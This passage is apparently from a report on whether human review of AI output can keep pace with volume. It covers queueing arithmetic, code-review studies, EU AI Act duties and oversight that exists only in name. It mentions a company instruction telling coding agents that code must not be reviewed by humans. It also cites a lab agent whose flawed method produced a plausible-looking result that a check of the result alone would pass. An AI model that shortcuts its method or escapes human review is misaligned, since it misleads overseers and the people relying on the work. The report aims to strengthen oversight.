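Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the available time that the work takes up. The quantity c² measures how much task times vary, as their variance divided by the square of their average. If every task takes the same time, c² is 0. For one reviewer checking answers before they go out, at an average of 6 minutes each, the waits are:

| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Wait if every task takes 6 minutes (c² = 0) | Wait if task times vary (c² = 1) | Wait if they vary widely (c² = 3) |
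|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |

This reviewer receives eight answers an hour at 80% utilisation and nine and a half at 95%. That 19% increase in arrivals makes the wait almost five times as long. Real waits may be longer, because the formula assumes that tasks arrive independently, whereas claimants tend to write in bursts after a rule change or a missed payment.

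The formula matters most when someone is waiting for the review, as with escalations and answers that need approval. A weekly random sample can wait a few days without much harm, so its reviewers can safely be busier.

### Errors that come back as work

An AI draft saves time when a reviewer can check it faster than a person could write it. But a mistake that gets past the reviewer may return later as a complaint or an appeal. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore count the human time for an AI-assisted task as

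total time = review time + (chance of a missed error × time to put it right)

In their invented example, a person needs 60 minutes on average to do a task by hand. With AI, review takes 30 minutes, but 15% of the drafts come back and need a further 2 hours 20 minutes each. The average is 51 minutes, a saving of 15%. The times vary much more, however, with c² at 1.25 instead of 0.10, and this can cancel out the gain:

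| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, the AI-assisted team keeps people waiting longer than the manual team does, even though it is faster on the average task. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that even a modest saving in average task time shortens waits more than the variation in task times lengthens them.

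A 15% time saving per task is enough only if a team is slightly overloaded. A team with 100 hours available and 110 hours of manual work has to use AI for about 61% of its tasks to stop the backlog from growing. With 120 hours of manual work, using AI for every task still leaves 102 hours of work, which is more than the team can do.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route will look more efficient than it is if mistakes create work for somebody outside the team. This is a serious problem in benefits advice, because a carer who is wrongly told she cannot claim, and gives up, creates no rework for the service. If efficiency were judged by rework, the service would look more efficient as more people gave up.

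### Why overloaded reviewers check less

People often explain hasty review as complacency, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can also be a sensible response to a long queue. Suppose a reviewer glances at a draft and judges that it has a probability π of being wrong. A missed error costs K. Checking the draft for a time r reduces the chance of a missed error to π × e^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the checking is. Each unit of checking time also costs θ, because everyone else in the queue has to wait. The reviewer wants to minimise

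πK × e^(−κr) + θr

The best checking time is

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

when π is greater than θ/(κK), and zero otherwise. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts fall below the threshold and go out unchecked, and the rest get less attention.

In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo change only the mix of work, so that risky drafts become more common. The extra checking makes the queue longer, so reviewers let riskier drafts through unchecked. The risk above which they check a draft rises from about 11% to about 33%. With the example's settings, a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get about half an hour of checking before the change and none after it.

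The calculation uses invented values, and no data from a real team support the size of the effect. It also assumes that reviewers can judge a draft's risk at a glance, which is doubtful when wrong answers read as well as right ones. The rule is sensible only if K includes the harm to claimants. A team under pressure to clear its queue may count only the cost of complaints and check even less. In either case, telling reviewers to be more careful does not shorten the queue.

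### A software company under pressure to produce more

The best field evidence on growing volume comes from code review. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

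The company reached its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
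| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 got a written comment from a person and 11 got no human review. By the end, when there were more pull requests, the figures on the same scale were about 65 and 99. People were therefore doing a larger number of careful reviews, but the number of changes with no human review had grown ninefold. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

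He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or these measures may miss most of the damage, since they do not cover security faults, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it.

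The result only partly applies to advice work. Programmers can run automatic tests that catch some faults without anyone reading the code, and faulty software often fails visibly. A benefits service has fewer such checks, so it would be even less reassuring if complaints stayed flat after a cut in human review.

A larger dataset suggests that review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI involvement throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for most of it. The number of review comments per line also fell for every kind of change, including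 changes with no detected AI involvement. An operator that tracks review only of its AI output could miss a decline in review of its other work.

### How long extra capacity lasts

Hiring reviewers helps for a limited time if the load keeps growing by a percentage each year. Naito assumes that the load grows at an annual rate g, and that capacity starts at s times the load and then grows by a fixed amount each year, a fraction a of its starting level. The load overtakes capacity after t years, where

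(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + at)

With no further hiring, a is zero and t = ln s / ln(1 + g). At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity buys ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent cut of 95% in the load buys only 11.4 years. Reducing the growth rate has a larger effect:

| Annual growth in load | Time that doubling capacity buys |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years |
| 15% | 5.0 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

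Steady hiring helps less than managers might expect. Suppose a team starts with 50% more capacity than it needs, its load grows by 30% a year, and it adds a tenth of its original capacity every year. The load exceeds the team's capacity after about 28 months, compared with 19 months if it hires nobody.

The arithmetic is sound, but Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has fitted it to a real institution. The hypothesis also assumes open submission, where anybody can send in more work and the institution has to review it. Many operators instead decide when to launch, which topics to cover and how many people to invite. Growth also has limits, since a benefits service cannot have more users than there are people who need advice. Similarly, Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its own caseload.

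More importantly, the result applies only to review work that grows with volume. Suppose the benefits service has seven reviewers, who provide 175 hours a week. They read the ten segment samples, handle escalations and read every conversation about eviction. Only the last two tasks grow with volume, at 6.5 hours for every 1,000 conversations:

| Conversations a week | Escalations and eviction cases | Segment samples | Total | Utilisation |
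|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65 hours | 75 hours | 140 hours | 80% |
| 12,700 | 83 hours | 75 hours | 158 hours | 90% |
| 15,400 | 100 hours | 75 hours | 175 hours | 100% |
| 20,000 | 130 hours | 75 hours | 205 hours | 117% |

At 30% annual growth, the service reaches full capacity after about 20 months. It would do so after only ten if all its review work grew with volume, as happens when an operator checks every output. This is a strong reason to check every output only on topics where an error could do serious harm.

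When reviewers are short of time, segment sampling is likely to suffer first, because claimants are waiting for replies to escalations. In the table, urgent work at 20,000 conversations a week would leave only 45 of the 75 hours that samples need. The service would gradually stop looking for errors that nobody reports, while its figures would show prompt replies and fewer known mistakes. It can prevent this by reserving hours that can be used only for sampling.

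### What an overloaded operator can do

At 20,000 conversations a week, the benefits service would need about 256 hours of capacity to return to 80% utilisation, so it would have to hire four more reviewers. Hiring is the most direct remedy, and the right one if the service intends to stay at that size. But new reviewers need training before they can judge answers reliably, and experienced colleagues have to take time from their own reading to train them. Hiring is therefore much less effective after the backlog has appeared than before an expansion.

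Automating the grading can reduce the reading or add to it. A grader that marks 8% of 20,000 conversations as wrong produces 1,600 reports, which would take 160 hours to check. Some evidence of this problem comes from open-source software. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after adopting an AI code reviewer. People also submitted more changes in the first month, so the tool seems to have attracted extra work. The benefits service could limit the reading by checking a fixed number of the grader's reports each week. The grader would then affect which conversations reviewers read but not how many, though it would still miss some errors.

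Some software developers go further and give up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Opponents say people have to remain accountable, while others would keep human review for selected concerns. Dropping human review is easier to defend where a program can test whether the work is correct. No program can test whether an assistant has understood a carer's circumstances, so keeping human review for selected concerns suits the benefits service best.

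The operator can also narrow what the system does. In 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Naito reports that arXiv blamed a surge of submissions written largely with the help of language models. If the benefits service had 20,000 conversations a week and stopped answering questions about eviction, staff would spend 30 fewer hours a week reading. But about 300 people a week would need an adviser instead, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, so the staff's total work would increase. The change might still be worth making, because a wrong answer about eviction can lead to someone losing their home, but only if the advisers have time to take the calls.

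A simpler option is to cap volume, as arXiv did in October 2026 when it limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes that institutions also cap reviewers' hours and carry unfinished cases over to the next period. This keeps each review thorough, but if work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can complete it, the backlog grows without limit and the institution has to decide whom to turn away. Turning people away may be acceptable for a journal, but a benefits service that limited each person to two conversations a month would mostly turn away people with complicated lives, who may need the most help.

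Slowing expansion is the least disruptive option for an operator that controls its own launch, because nobody loses a service they already rely on, though people outside the launch area go without the assistant for longer. The benefits service could open to a new region only while utilisation is below 80% and samples from the existing segments show an acceptable error rate. It should choose both limits before the launch, when there is less pressure to relax them. In a related recommendation, He and colleagues advise software companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

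For the benefits service, the best plan is probably to expand slowly, hire before each stage, and keep eviction questions with advisers as long as they have time for them. A cap makes sense as an emergency measure. If the service does none of these, its reviewers will have to skim to keep up.

### Legal duties and oversight in name only

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes monitoring how they operate and dealing with anomalies. Article 26 requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

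These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The list includes systems that assess, for a public authority, whether somebody is eligible for essential benefits. It could therefore cover an assistant that assessed individual claims for the authority, but probably not one that only explains the rules.

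The Act does not specify how many outputs one person may oversee or how long each check should take. Naito criticizes such rules for defining what reviewers must do but not how capacity should keep up with volume. An operator could appoint a trained person with the power to stop the system and still give that person far too much to read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this satisfies the requirement for "necessary support".

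In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that this kind of nominal oversight is already common with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Developers give users approval prompts and pause buttons, but a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. The report describes four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of its work, being able to control it, and being able to intervene in time. People who oversee agents without these conditions may become "moral crumple zones", meaning that they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

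Review can take much longer when reviewers need to check an agent's method as well as its result. In one of the report's cases, researchers in a biology laboratory asked an agent to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group, but its answer happened to fall within the permitted range, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record runs to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the benefits service replaced its assistant with agents that produced records of this length, reading 750 a week would take 375 hours instead of 75.

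Passi and Singh recommend that operators assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and subject knowledge it requires. They also recommend that operators secure access to incident records and have independent reviewers examine each incident. The evidence comes largely from fieldwork in one laboratory, so it is much more useful for understanding how oversight fails than for estimating how often. The report does not test whether its recommendations would prevent failures.

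An operator can still check for the most obvious shortage, which is reviewers' time. Suppose the benefits service told the public that a person approves every answer, and assigned five reviewers to do this for 25 hours a week each. They would have 45 seconds for each of the 10,000 weekly conversations, an eighth of the six minutes they need to compare one with the guidance.
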